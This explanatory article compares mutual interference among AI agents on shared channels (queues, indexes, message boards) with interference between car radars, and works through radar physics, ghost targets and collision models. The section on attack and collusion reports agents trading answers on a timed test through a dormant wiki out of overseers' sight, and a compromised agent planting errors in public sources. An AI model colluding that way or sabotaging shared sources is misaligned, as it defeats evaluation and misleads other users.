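# How AI agents can degrade one another's observations as their numbers grow: lessons from car radar and shared radio spectrum

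## What it means for agents to share a channel

Machines that observe the world through a shared medium can degrade one another's observations just by working normally, which engineers call mutual interference. The best-studied case is car radar. Carmakers keep adding radars, and most of them transmit in the same few gigahertz of spectrum. AI agents may have a similar problem. These are programs built on an AI model that take actions over several steps for a user, such as searching, booking or writing code. Agents read the same web pages, status reports and queues, and their activity changes what the next agent finds there.

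Two cars approach each other at a road crossing, each with a front radar in the same band. *Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars* (2018) works through an example with identical radars that start transmitting at the same moment, 70 metres apart. The first car's radar receives its own echo from the oncoming car and correctly places that car at 70 metres. It also receives the other radar's transmission, a strong signal that looks exactly like an echo from something 35 metres away, where there is nothing. The false distance is half the real one because a radar halves the travel time to account for an echo's trip out and back, but the other car's signal travelled only one way.

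*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an AI counterpart. Each of 16 agents had one job and chose between two simulated servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one version, the agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, also read a shared report of how many requests each server had received, served and refused in the previous round. All 16 first went to A. The report then showed 16 requests at A and none at B, so the ten agents that A had refused all went to B. Eight of them were refused there and went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the report, the refused agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner. The report was accurate, but it was a poor guide because all the other agents were following it too.

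### How a chirp radar measures distance and speed

The radars in question transmit chirps, pulses whose frequency rises steadily over a few microseconds. (The technical name is frequency-modulated continuous-wave radar, or FMCW.) The rising frequency serves as a clock. Haritha K, Sukumaran and Singh (2022), in *Slotted ALOHA and CSMA Protocols for FMCW Radar Networks*, set out the steps. A chirp leaves the antenna, meets an object at distance d, and returns after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A mixer, a circuit that outputs the difference between two frequencies, compares the returning echo with whatever the radar is sending at that instant. If the chirp's frequency climbs at a slope h, the difference is

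f = 2dh/c

This is the beat frequency, and it is proportional to distance. The radar filters out beat frequencies above a cut-off, which sets its maximum range, and breaks the rest into a spectrum. Each peak stands for an object. In the two-car example, the oncoming car produced a peak at 23.33 MHz and the false object produced one at 11.67 MHz, half that frequency, so the false object appeared half as far away.

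Two objects close together produce two peaks close together, and at some point the peaks merge. A receiver that listens for the length of one chirp, T, can separate two frequencies only if they differ by more than 1/T. For objects at distances d₁ and d₂, that means 2h(d₁ − d₂)/c must exceed 1/T. Slope times duration is simply the chirp's bandwidth B, the range of frequencies that it sweeps, so the smallest separation that the radar can resolve is

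Δd = c/2B

*Radar Congestion Study* (Buller, Wilson and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road-safety agency, gives the example of a radar that needs a bandwidth of 150 MHz to resolve 1 metre. The formula also explains much of the crowding, since finer resolution requires more bandwidth. Many car radars use 200 MHz or more, and five radars using 200 MHz each fill the band from 76 to 77 GHz with no gaps between them. US regulators extended the band to 81 GHz in 2017, which makes room for 25 such radars, still not many for a busy motorway.

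Measuring speed takes more than one chirp. *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a radar sends a run of consecutive chirps, called a frame, and then pauses. A frame can hold about 2,000 chirps. A moving car travels perhaps a millimetre between chirps, far too little to change the beat frequency noticeably. But the radio wave is only about 4 millimetres long, so the movement does change the echo's phase (the wave's position in its cycle). The radar calculates the car's speed from how fast the phase changes over the frame. Each frame thus gives one snapshot of the scene, a list of objects with their distances and speeds.

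### Channel, victim and interferer

A shared channel is any medium through which several agents get information and on which their activity leaves a trace. Examples include radio bands, search indexes, status pages, message boards and queues. A printed dictionary is not a shared channel, because looking up a word changes nothing for the next reader. Some designers want agents to leave traces. In *Situating AI Agents in their World* (2025), agents each perceive only part of the environment around them and communicate mainly by modifying it. More often the trace is a side effect, as when an agent repeats a failed request and lengthens the queue for everyone else.

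Mutual interference is the loss of observation quality that agents cause one another by ordinary use of a shared channel, without intent to harm. The victim is the receiver whose observation suffers, and the interferer is the transmitter responsible. *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* (Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues, 2026) simulates highways on which every car carries radar. It calls the interfering radar an "attacker" but specifies that the interference is not deliberate. On such a highway, most radars are victim and interferer at the same time.

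The victim radar cannot just ignore other transmissions, because its receiver gets only the total signal and has to work back to the parts. *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform* (2025) models that signal as the sum of the echo from the object, a term for each interferer, and noise. An agent that reads a web page has much the same problem, because the text is not sorted into what other agents added or caused and what was there independently of them.

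Degraded input is an observation that other agents' activity has made less accurate, less complete or out of date, whether or not the receiver notices.

### False, late, or true until everyone acts on it

The most obvious damage is false content. In radar, engineers call a false object, like the one at 35 metres, a ghost target. For AI agents, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, ran debates among three agents that all followed the same rules. None had been told to deceive, but some had read a misleading passage. A relevant false passage lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 0.12 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. In debate, the misinformed agent often passed on the wrong answer, and some of its peers adopted it. Because the experimenters supplied the original falsehood, the result shows how an error spreads but not how often one arises.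 Falsehoods can also spread through memory that several agents share. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026), filters that relied on agreement, consistency or the authority of the source each let through some falsehoods, which reached another agent's answer.

Overload, by contrast, removes or delays information. Haritha K and colleagues note that when two radio stations in a communication network transmit to the same receiver at once, the receiver can decode neither message. Something similar happens at GitHub, where much of the world's software is developed. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, wrote in April 2026 that agents' share in software work had accelerated sharply since the previous December, and that the company had raised its planning target from ten times its capacity to thirty. At that scale, Fedorov wrote, "queues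 deepen", "indexes fall behind" and "retries amplify traffic". An index that has fallen behind returns results that were correct at an earlier time.

GitHub's availability report for August (GitHub, 2026) describes such an overload on 26 August. A burst of events reached a database already near its limit, and automated jobs failed to start or waited far longer than normal. GitHub does not break the burst down by origin, so it is unknown how much of it came from agents. Data can also be late for reasons other than interference. Six days earlier, the status pages for GitHub's own coding agent lagged behind the agent's actual work in an incident that began with an outage at a database provider.

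A report can also be true when it is sent and become false once its readers act on it. This happens on a small scale in radio under listen-before-talk, the rule that a device must sense the channel and transmit only if it finds it free. If two radars listen at the same instant, both find the channel free and start transmitting, so it is no longer free.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) produced the same effect with 50 agents and two identical roads in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*. Travel time on a road rose from about 20 minutes when it was nearly empty to 100 when everyone took it. In one test, the researchers began broadcasting the previous day's true travel times after almost all the agents had settled on one road. In the next round, 96 to 100% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, and the average journey took 94 to 100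 minutes, compared with 60 under an even split. The crowding eased only over the following rounds.

Forecasts can also fail in the opposite direction. In the same study, journeys averaged 64 minutes when agents received a tip that only named the quieter road. When the tip also warned that many drivers would probably switch to that road, nearly all the agents avoided it, so the predicted crowd never formed and the average rose to 95 minutes. Checking the message's source or timestamp would not have helped any of them.

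### Attack, collusion and training on model output

To the receiver, mutual interference can look the same as an attack. On 27 April 2026 parts of GitHub showed no search results because the search system was overloaded, and GitHub suspects a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A surge of agents with no ill intent could have had the same effect. Attacks differ from mutual interference in their purpose. A jammer transmits to blind a receiver, and someone who plants instructions on a web page wants to steer the agents that read it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) describes sabotage of a shared channel, in which a compromised agent slips subtle errors into Wikipedia articles or public code, harming every agent that relies on them.

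Whether content is true does not show whether it was meant to mislead. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studies attacks that use true evidence to lead agents to a chosen belief. False content can also arise without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent wrote records to its own memory and later read them. After the first step, every false record came from the agent itself, in good faith, yet the store still ended up as much as 99% false. A detector for planted material would have had nothing to find. Intent also affects which remedy will work, because an attacker will work around a common rule, while an ordinary interferer may have every reason to follow one.

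Collusion is different because the colluding agents want their messages to reach one another. Fortune (2026) reported that in 2026 agents deployed by OpenAI used a largely dormant German-language programming wiki as a message board. They traded answers there on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The channel worked well for those agents, but their edits might still have interfered with an unrelated agent that came to the wiki for programming help. Agents can also coordinate well while believing something false. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) compares the wiki case with another incident, in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves around a mistaken belief about how their work would be judged. Simon concludes that coordination, accurate belief and authorised action do not always occur together. Colluding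 agents can also target outsiders. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of agents that generate content which seems to come from several independent sources.

Finally, mutual interference differs from the decline of models trained on other models' output. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* (2026) models how errors from an AI system spread among people, enter the material on which developers train the system, and reappear in its later answers. That damage is in the model's weights, the numbers set by training, so a clean web page does not undo it. Mutual interference does not change the weights, so an agent's observation recovers as soon as it receives a clean input. Interference can still lead to training damage, since a page that agents spoil today may be training material next year.

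### A post that misleads some readers and informs others

Suppose an agent posts a note on a message board, and the note leaves some readers better informed and others worse informed. Has the agent interfered with anyone?

Whether a message does harm depends on who reads it. Even a false statement harms only some of its readers. When Becker and colleagues gave agents a false passage written for a different question, accuracy usually moved by no more than 0.06, although one model lost 0.19 on moral judgments. A true statement can also help some readers and mislead others. *POIROT* (2026) tested teams of agents that had to work out which member had caused a failure. In a simulated trading team, one data feed contained an obvious but harmless oddity, and most agents mentioned it in their reports. When the agents read one another's reports before voting, they tended to blame the analyst whom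 everyone had mentioned. Accuracy fell sharply except when that analyst or one particular colleague really was at fault.

So whether a post counts as interference depends on who is reading it and what question that reader is trying to answer. In radar engineering, Bazzi and colleagues similarly use the term "potential interferer" for a radar whose signal enters another radar's field of view and may or may not do damage, depending on frequencies and timing. A post on a board is a potential interferer in the same sense. We can tell whether it interfered by comparing what the reader concluded with what it would have concluded if the other agents had posted nothing.

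That test excludes some losses that seem to belong. In another part of the server experiment, Ezaki and colleagues let a failed server recover while the official report still listed it as down, then showed the agents a true record that it had just served a request. Missed deadlines fell from 34.1 to 14.1% with GPT-6 Luna and from 29.7 to 18.8% with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. With Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite they rose from 25.0 to 31.8%, as its agents sent fewer requests to the recovered server. The record was accurate and newer than the report, so by the definition it did not degrade anyone's input. The Gemini agents did worse because of how they used good information. With a radar, one can check the list of objects against the road before the car brakes. With a language model, it is harder to tell a misreading from a poor decision, because the experiment recorded only what each agent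 chose, and both errors can lead to the same choice.

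## How one radar corrupts another's measurements

A car radar measures very faint echoes, because its signal has to travel to an object, scatter off it and travel back, losing strength both ways. A transmission from another car's radar travels only one way, so it usually arrives far stronger than those echoes.

### Why interference is stronger than the echo

Take two cars that face each other at a distance R, with identical radars transmitting on the same frequency at the same time. Each radar transmits with power P at wavelength λ. Its antennas have a gain G, the factor by which they concentrate power in one direction. The power that one radar receives directly from the other is

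P_direct = PG²λ² / (4πR)²

The signal spreads out like the surface of a growing sphere, so at twice the distance only a quarter of the power arrives. An echo spreads like this twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. It also depends on the object's reflecting area σ, which engineers call the radar cross-section. Buller, Garbarino and colleagues, in *Estimating Expected Levels of Mutual Interference in Automotive Radar*, give the formula for the echo:

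P_echo = PG²λ²σ / ((4π)³R⁴)

At twice the distance, the echo has only a sixteenth of the power. If we divide the direct power by the echo power, everything about the radars themselves cancels out:

P_direct / P_echo = 4πR² / σ

*Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies to Counteract Large-Scale FMCW Automotive Radar* (Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) uses a σ of 10 square metres for a car, following the European standards body ETSI. With that value, the interference is about 12,600 times (41 dB) as strong as the echo at 100 metres and 126 times as strong at 10 metres. The two would be equal only at about 90 centimetres.

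A radar can therefore receive interference from much further away than it can detect objects. Miccoli and colleagues model a front radar that detects objects up to 350 metres away. In their model, the direct, unobstructed signal from another such radar stays above the receiver's own noise out to about 2.7 kilometres.

A signal that bounces off a third car is much weaker than a direct one. If that car is 50 metres from both radars, the interference is as weak as a direct signal from 2.8 kilometres away. It can still matter when two cars drive side by side behind a third. Each radar then receives its own echo and the other radar's reflected signal at about the same strength, since both have travelled about the same distance.

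For this interference to occur, each radar must be in the other's field of view, and their signals must overlap in both frequency and time, according to *Studies related to surveillance radar equipment* (2017), a report by European telecoms regulators' Electronic Communications Committee (ECC). A typical radar measures for 6 to 20 milliseconds, then switches its transmitter off for 30 to 40 milliseconds while it processes the data. Two radars on the same frequency can therefore miss each other in many cycles.

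### Raised noise and ghost targets

When the signals overlap, how much the interference corrupts the measurement depends on the shape of the interfering chirp. The mixer outputs the difference in frequency between the radar's chirp and the signal it receives. For an echo of the radar's own chirp, this difference is constant, so the echo appears as a single peak in the spectrum.

An interfering chirp with a different slope produces a short burst in the victim's recording instead of such a peak. Suppose the victim's frequency climbs by 26 MHz per microsecond and the interferer's by 10. The difference between them changes by 16 MHz every microsecond, so it crosses a receiving band 25 MHz wide in under two microseconds, out of a chirp of about 19. A burst this short contains many frequencies, and a chirp radar converts each frequency to a distance, so the burst adds a little power at every distance.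 Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, recorded such bursts in a radar's raw data. With five interferers on, the bursts covered part of each chirp, and later processing smeared them into bands of noise.

The result is a higher noise floor, the background level below which a receiver cannot pick out a real signal, so weak objects disappear from the list. Engineers call this uncorrelated interference, and the radar's processing partly protects against it. The generic long-range radar that Buller and colleagues modelled divides its range into 200 cells. An echo collects in one cell, while power from a chirp unlike the radar's own spreads over all 200. This lowers the interference in any one cell by 23 dB, reducing an excess of 41 dB to 18 dB.

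Correlated interference occurs when the interfering chirp has the same form as the victim radar's own. The frequency difference between the two chirps is constant, so processing concentrates the interfering power in a single peak, which the radar reports as a ghost target. In the earlier example of two cars 70 metres apart, with a radar cross-section σ of 10 square metres, the ghost would appear at 35 metres and be about 6,000 times as strong as the real car's echo.

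A ghost appears only if the interfering signal happens to arrive at the right time. A radar with a maximum range of 350 metres accepts only signals that arrive within about 2.3 microseconds of the start of its own chirp. The timing must also match from chirp to chirp, or the signal's power will not build up in one place over the frame. The ECC concluded that raised noise is the main effect unless two radars synchronise by accident.

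Bazzi and colleagues are more worried about ghosts, arguing that although manufacturers may choose different settings, only a limited number are in use, so correlated interference is likely and may be a serious safety risk. In interviews in 2017, some manufacturers told Buller and colleagues that their hardware could perform worse near similar units. But Miccoli and colleagues, from the same group as Bazzi, add that radars for different functions, such as long-range front radars and medium-range corner radars, typically use different bands. The most likely source of a ghost is therefore a radar that does the same job on another car, such as the front radar of an oncoming one. None of these researchers counted the settings in use on real roads, so how likely such ghosts are is still a matter of judgement.

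### How much range a radar loses

The effect of raised noise on range follows from the fourth-power law. To stand out as clearly as before, an echo has to grow by the same factor as the noise. Echo power rises as the fourth power when distance shrinks, so the distance has to shrink only by the fourth root of that factor:

new range / old range = 10^(−n/40)

where n is the rise in noise in decibels. A rise of 10 dB, a factor of ten, leaves 10^(−0.25), or 56% of the range. The same law that makes echoes so weak also makes range fall quite slowly as noise rises.

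The ECC report studied how roadside radars that monitor traffic affect car radars. Engineers tested one at an airfield at Neuhausen in Germany with car radars from three manufacturers, and simulated the same situations. The roadside radar was mounted 4 metres high, turned one to four times a second and had a beam 1.8 degrees wide. They found that it raised the car radars' noise by 5 to 10 dB. According to the report, a 10 dB rise shortens a radar's detection range by 45%.

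The ECC looked for the worst case in open country, with one roadside radar and one car radar. The effect was also brief, because the roadside radar's beam turns four times a second and points at a given car for at most 1.25 of every 250 milliseconds. Most of the car radar's measurements are therefore unaffected. The ECC suspected a larger effect in tunnels, where walls reflect the signal, but had no good model of how radar signals travel there.

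How the car uses the radar's list of objects determines whether a shorter range or a ghost is more dangerous. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, uses objects up to 250 metres away. Raised noise affects it first, because a 45% loss of range cuts that distance to about 140 metres. However, the ECC classes it as a comfort function, and an attentive driver can brake instead.

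Emergency braking works at up to 50 metres and often uses a radar that can detect a car at 160 metres. After the same loss, that radar still detects a car at about 90 metres, which leaves plenty of margin. But an object that reflects a tenth as much as a car is detectable at only 90 metres before the loss and 50 metres after it. Pedestrians and cyclists reflect much less than cars, so raised noise can leave no margin for detecting them.

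Ghosts are most dangerous when the car acts without the driver's input. A false object in the lane ahead could trigger hard braking with a lorry close behind. Blind-spot monitoring only warns the driver, so a ghost causes a needless alert. Raised noise is worse for blind-spot monitoring because it can hide a real car, and a driver who gets no warning may pull out in front of it.

### The US Radar Congestion Study

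In 2018 Buller and colleagues estimated how a higher noise level would affect a collision-warning system. They first calculated the interference a car would receive on a two-lane road. The oncoming cars were 15 metres apart on average, and each carried the same long-range radar, operating at a random frequency between 76 and 77 GHz. A 200 MHz chirp covers a fifth of that band, and the radars transmitted half the time, so the researchers counted a tenth of each interferer's power and added up the total for the lane.

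The interference totalled about 50 billionths of a watt in each of the victim radar's distance cells. The study's reference echo, from an object of 1 square metre at 100 metres, was about 20 trillionths of a watt. The interference was therefore 34 dB stronger than the echo, although the study's summary gives nearly 40 dB. The higher figure may come from an earlier calculation. Slides from the US road-safety agency, NHTSA's *Estimating Impacts of Mutual Interference of Automotive Radars*, put the gap at 38 dB in January 2018.

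The researchers then fed the interference into a simulated warning system as noise. The victim's car drove at 80 km/h towards a car 200 metres ahead that was travelling at 20 km/h. Without interference, the system tracked the slower car continuously from 196 metres until the collision. With interference, continuous tracking began only at 21 metres. At those speeds, the time left to react fell from almost 12 seconds to about 1.3.

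The fourth-power law gives nearly the same answer. The simulated car had a reflecting area of 10 square metres, so at 100 metres its echo was ten times as strong as the reference echo but about 250 times weaker than the interference. The fourth root of 250 is about 4, so the echo matches the interference when the car is four times closer, at 25 metres. The law also explains why more spectrum helped little. Spreading the radars over the band from 76 to 81 GHz cuts the average interference to a fifth. The fourth root of 5 is about 1.5, so the tracking distance should grow by about that factor, and it rose from 11% of normal to 16%.

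Reflected interference did much less harm. When a stream of cars overtook the victim and their signals bounced off the car ahead, the long-range radar lost no tracking distance and a medium-range one lost 12%.

Rear-facing radars, such as those that watch the blind spot, fared worst. The formula above gives an excess of 32 dB for a car 35 metres behind with an identical radar. But the car behind has a long-range front radar with ten times the transmitting power and ten times the antenna gain, which adds 20 dB, for a total of 52 dB. After allowing for random frequencies, the researchers arrived at 48 dB, which their summary gives as "nearly 50". They calculated this case but did not simulate it, so they give no figure for the loss of range. The interference may also last longer than it would from an oncoming car, because a following car can stay in place for a long time.

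Buller and colleagues simulated a generic radar with no special defences against interference. They left out ghosts, because these depend on the details of each radar's signal and processing, and assumed open space, in which no car blocks another's signal. On real roads, cars often block one another's signals. In a simulation by Longman and colleagues of a crowded six-lane highway, only 23 of 334 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the victim. The 11% is best read as an estimate for an unprotected radar in a bad position. Buller and colleagues recommended checking the calculated power on a test track.

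### Tests with up to 30 real radars

Longman and colleagues, engineers at General Motors, have since run staged tests with real radars. In one outdoor test, they placed 15 weak short-range radars 5, 10 and 15 metres from the victim to stand in for long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 metres. The substitution relies on the square law for direct signals, by which a radar 11 times closer needs only 1/121 of the power to cause the same interference. With all 15 on, the victim's noise floor rose by 6.5 dB, which by the fourth-power law shortens its range by 31%. The team's simulation of the set-up agreed with the measured noise to within 1.5 dB.

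A different radar did worse in another outdoor test, with 30 interferers. Its maximum range fell from 200 metres to 80, which by the same law corresponds to a loss of about 16 dB. An object at 180 metres became harder to detect with 7 interferers on and disappeared after 12. Signal quality dropped most sharply when the team switched on the last ten, whose chirps resembled the victim's. This is some evidence that similar radars do more harm, but the team tested those ten only with the other 20 already on.

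The similar chirps in that test weakened the signals from real objects. Raised noise can also hide real objects, or add false ones, depending on the victim radar's threshold, which is how strong a peak must be to count as an object. In another experiment, the engineers compared two radars in a chamber with walls that absorb reflections. One had a fixed threshold, and when the noise rose above it, the radar reported many objects that were not there. The other raised its threshold along with the noise, so it reported none of those false objects but missed weak objects that it had found before.

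The engineers chose where to put the radars and when to switch them on, so the tests do not show how often drivers meet such interference in ordinary traffic. The problem seems manageable for now, which Longman and colleagues attribute to the fairly small share of vehicles that carry radar. Bazzi and colleagues also consider it not yet critical. Both groups expect it to get worse as more cars carry radar.

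## How interference grows with the number of transmitters

Adding transmitters to a shared channel increases interference, but the rate of growth depends on what is measured. Some kinds of damage grow in proportion to the number of transmitters, while others grow much faster and then level off. The simplest law describing this growth comes from the radio networks of the early 1970s.

### Slotted ALOHA

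In an ALOHA system, many stations send packets over one radio channel whenever they have data to send. If two packets overlap, the receiver can read neither, so each station waits for a random time and tries again. In *ALOHA Packet System With and Without Slots and Capture*, Roberts (1972) proposed dividing time into slots, each as long as one packet, and letting stations start sending only at the beginning of a slot.

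Suppose that all the stations together send G packets per slot on average, counting repeats. Roberts treats the transmissions as a Poisson process, which means that they occur independently of one another at a steady average rate. The chance that no other packet falls into the same slot is then e^(−G). The useful traffic S, the average number of packets that get through per slot, is the number sent times the chance that each one gets through:

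S = G·e^(−G)

The slope of this curve is (1 − G)e^(−G), so S is highest at G = 1, where it equals 1/e, or 37%. Another 37% of the slots are then empty, and 26% contain collisions. Beyond the peak, extra transmissions destroy more packets than they deliver, so S falls to 27% at G = 2 and 15% at G = 3. Without slots, a packet can collide with any other that starts up to one packet length before or after it. This doubles the window for collisions and halves the peak to 18%.

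Retries make the fall worse. At total traffic G, a packet needs e^G attempts on average, which is 2.7 at the peak and 20 at G = 3. If the stations have 0.3 new packets to send per slot, the channel can deliver them at two levels of total traffic, G = 0.49 and G = 1.78. If a burst pushes traffic above the higher level, the channel delivers fewer packets than arrive, so more stations have to resend and traffic rises further. Roberts warned that the system is unstable at its maximum and recommended running it where half of all packets get through, which fills 35% of slots with useful traffic.

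Car radars send each frame on schedule and do not retry spoiled ones, so their traffic depends only on how many radars there are and how much each transmits. A good FM receiver can often pick out the stronger of two colliding packets, which by Roberts' calculation raises useful traffic to 60%. This does not help a radar, because the stronger signal is usually the interference.

Haritha K and colleagues applied slotted ALOHA to radars with identical chirps. Their slots last 1.3 microseconds, the time an echo takes to return from 200 metres away, and each chirp takes up K slots. Two radars interfere if one's chirp arrives within one slot of the start of the other's. If a single neighbour spoils a transmission with probability p, at least one neighbour in a group of M radars spoils it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(M−1).

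Radars can lower p by pausing for longer, but then they also observe less. For radars that send one chirp at a time, the researchers found that the best compromise is for a paused radar to start transmitting in any given slot with probability 1/(2M + 1 − K), where M is the number of radars and K is the chirp length in slots. For chirps 10 slots long, that is 1 in 11 with 10 radars and 1 in 191 with 100. Even at this rate, by their formula, a large group of radars achieves only about 18% of the clean transmissions that a central schedule could achieve. This matches the figure for ALOHA without slots, because the radars' clocks are not aligned either.

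When a radar sends several chirps in a row, transmitting more often can reduce interference on average. A radar that pauses briefly starts again with new timing, and each new start is another chance to clash with another radar. Two radars that never pause keep the same timing relative to each other, so an unlucky pair clashes every time and other pairs never do.

### From a spoiled chirp to a blind radar

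ALOHA counts every collision as a complete loss, but a car radar can lose some of the chirps in a frame and still detect the objects around it. It can also miss a frame without much danger. Bazzi and colleagues allow for both in their model and define a radar system's failure as the loss of three frames in a row.

Their main example is a front radar that uses 150 MHz chirps in a 3 GHz band, with settings from an ETSI report on a future radar band around 140 GHz. They compare several ways of choosing frequencies. In the one worked through here, the radar picks a new frequency at random for every frame.

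One simulation estimated how many radars could interfere with a car's radar on a highway with three lanes each way, where every car had the same radar. A radar counted as a potential interferer if its signal arrived directly or after one reflection and was at least as strong as the receiver's own noise. With 150 cars per kilometre, a front radar almost always had at least two potential interferers and sometimes more than 20.

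A potential interferer does damage only if its frequency is close enough to the victim's. A 150 MHz chirp in a 3,000 MHz band can start anywhere in a range W of 2,850 MHz. The researchers ignore overlaps of less than half a chirp, so two chirps clash only if their starting frequencies are less than 75 MHz apart. Call this limit D. The chance that two random points in the range lie closer together than D is

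D(2W − D)/W² = 75 × (5,700 − 75)/2,850² = 0.052

The signals must also overlap in time. The radar sends one 5.14-microsecond chirp at a random moment in each 6.42-microsecond interval. The receiver filters out all but 100 MHz of the 150 MHz that the chirp covers. When two radars transmit on overlapping frequencies, the chance that any one chirp spoils another is therefore 5.14/6.42 × 100/150, or 0.53.

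A frame of 2,000 chirps lasts 12.8 milliseconds, and so does the pause after it. The frames of two radars with this rhythm can overlap by anywhere from 0 to 2,000 chirps, with every length about equally likely. The victim loses the frame if at least 100 chirps, or 5%, are bad. Each overlapping chirp has a 0.53 chance of being bad, so it takes about 187 overlapping chirps to lose the frame. The probability of an overlap at least that long is (2,000 − 187)/2,000, or about 0.91.

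A single interferer spoils 4.7% of the victim's frames (0.052 × 0.91 ≈ 0.047). With N interferers, the share of spoiled frames is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^N, and the chance of three spoiled frames in a row is the cube of that share.

| Interferers | Frames lost | Chance of three losses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.0001 |
| 2 | 9.2% | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 21% | 0.010 |
| 10 | 38% | 0.056 |
| 20 | 62% | 0.24 |
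| 40 | 85% | 0.62 |

When there are few interferers, the probability of failure grows roughly with the cube of their number. Going from one to two makes a failure 7.4 times as likely, close to the factor of 8 that an exact cube would give. Growth then slows because new interferers increasingly hit frames that others have already spoiled. Going from 10 to 20 makes a failure 4.2 times as likely, and going from 20 to 40 makes it only 2.6 times as likely.

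The steep start also means that the average number of interferers can be misleading. A radar that always has 10 interferers fails with probability 0.056. A radar that has none half the time and 20 the other half also averages 10, but it fails with an average probability of 0.12.

Three lost frames leave the radar blind for 77 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels just under 3 metres. Bazzi and colleagues also calculate the average time between failures by dividing the 25.6 milliseconds from one frame to the next by the probability of failure. This gives about four minutes with one interferer and half a second with ten.

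The cubic growth depends on the radar choosing a new frequency for each frame. If all the radars kept their frequencies, an interferer that spoiled one frame would probably spoil the next two. In the same model, the probability that a single interferer causes three losses in a row would then rise from 0.0001 to 0.039, and failures would at first grow only in proportion to the number of interferers.

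The absolute figures are less certain than the shape of the curve. The model exaggerates the damage by treating every signal above the receiver's noise as equally harmful, although a direct signal from 50 metres away is nearly 3,000 times as strong as the weakest one that counts. It also misses some damage because it checks each interferer separately against the 5% limit. Two interferers that each spoil 3% of the chirps cause no loss in the model, though together they would exceed the limit.

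The model also assumes that the number of interferers stays the same over three frames, which seems reasonable for front radars. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2024), in *A Tool for the Statistical Investigation of the Automotive Radar Interference*, followed one simulated car with four corner radars and found that the number of interferers at each radar usually changed by at most one over 100 milliseconds.

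### When more cars mean less direct interference

The number of interferers on a road depends on the traffic, but it does not always rise with the number of cars, because cars also block one another's signals. In the 2024 simulations, the average number of direct interferers for a front radar rose with distance and then levelled off, because cars in between blocked signals from those further away. It levelled off at about 4 with 120 cars per kilometre, but at only 2 with 270.

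Reflected signals partly offset this, because more cars also provide more reflecting surfaces. With 150 cars per kilometre, some front radars had up to 30 potential interferers whose signals arrived by reflection. In their later study, Bazzi and colleagues compared 60, 150 and 270 cars per kilometre and found that the total number of interferers for front radars kept rising with density, even as the number of direct interferers fell.

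Corner radars, by contrast, face more direct and reflected interferers as traffic gets denser. They transmit with much less power than front radars, so interference reaches them from at most about 120 metres away. Most of it comes from across a few lanes, where there is little room for another car to block it.

Bazzi and colleagues conclude that dense but not congested traffic is worst for front radars. Their results support this only in part, because they also report that failures generally become more likely as density rises. One reason may be that the model counts a faint reflection the same as a strong direct signal. If it weighted signals by strength, blocking the direct ones would help more.

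Longman and colleagues simulated the victim radar's whole processing chain. On the crowded highway, 23 of 334 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the victim, compared with 33 of 143 and 31 of 49 in lighter traffic. Without countermeasures, the victim detected its target less often with 143 vehicles than with 334. It detected the target over 95% of the time in the emptiest scenario, but less than 20% of the time in the worst cases, where most vehicles carried radar.

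Interference probably falls less in heavy traffic than the simulation by Longman and colleagues suggests. They let signals reflect off roadside walls but not off other vehicles, which could only block them. On real roads, signals reflect off both. Bazzi and colleagues modelled reflections from vehicles but included no walls. Both groups agree that direct interference falls in heavy traffic.

Interference also depends on the number of radars per car. Longman and colleagues compared cars with one, three and seven radars, and detection fell most steeply with seven. Adding radars to a car increases the number of transmitters without adding anything to block their signals.

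### Models with cars placed at random

A simulation gives results for one road. Stochastic geometry, the mathematics of randomly placed points, gives formulas that apply to many roads, but it requires simpler assumptions.

Al-Hourani, Evans and colleagues (2016), in *Stochastic Geometry Methods for Modelling Automotive Radar Interference*, modelled a front radar facing oncoming traffic. They compared cars placed completely at random with cars spaced equally, reasoning that real traffic lies somewhere in between. In their model, there are λ cars per metre of road, and each oncoming radar overlaps with the front radar in time and frequency with probability ξ. The model leaves out blocking and reflections. It also treats all interference as noise rather than as ghost targets, which a European research project had found unlikely.

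When received power falls with the square of distance, the average interference is proportional to

ξλ/δ

where δ is the distance beyond which oncoming cars are inside the radar's beam. For a beam 15 degrees wide and lanes 10 metres apart, δ is 76 metres. A narrower beam makes δ larger and so reduces the interference. Whether the cars are evenly or randomly spaced makes no difference to the average and very little to how much the interference varies. For a law about numbers this is convenient, because it means that one can ignore exactly where each transmitter is.

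Measurements by Longman and colleagues fit the prediction that interference power grows in proportion to the number of radars. In a test chamber, they switched on 5, 15 and then 30 interferers, all 7 metres from the victim radar. The victim's noise floor rose by 2.5, 5 and 8 dB respectively. At all three counts, each interferer added on average between 0.14 and 0.18 times the power of the victim's own noise.

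Detection range reacts more slowly because of the fourth-power law. The three noise levels reduce range by 13, 25 and 37%, so six times as many interferers caused nearly three times the loss. The cubic growth in the failure model is much steeper because a failure requires several bad frames to coincide, while range loss depends on the average noise.

Al-Hourani and colleagues also calculated how likely a radar is to detect its target in the worst case, where it receives interference from every distance and its own noise is negligible. The probability is

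erfc(Cξλ)

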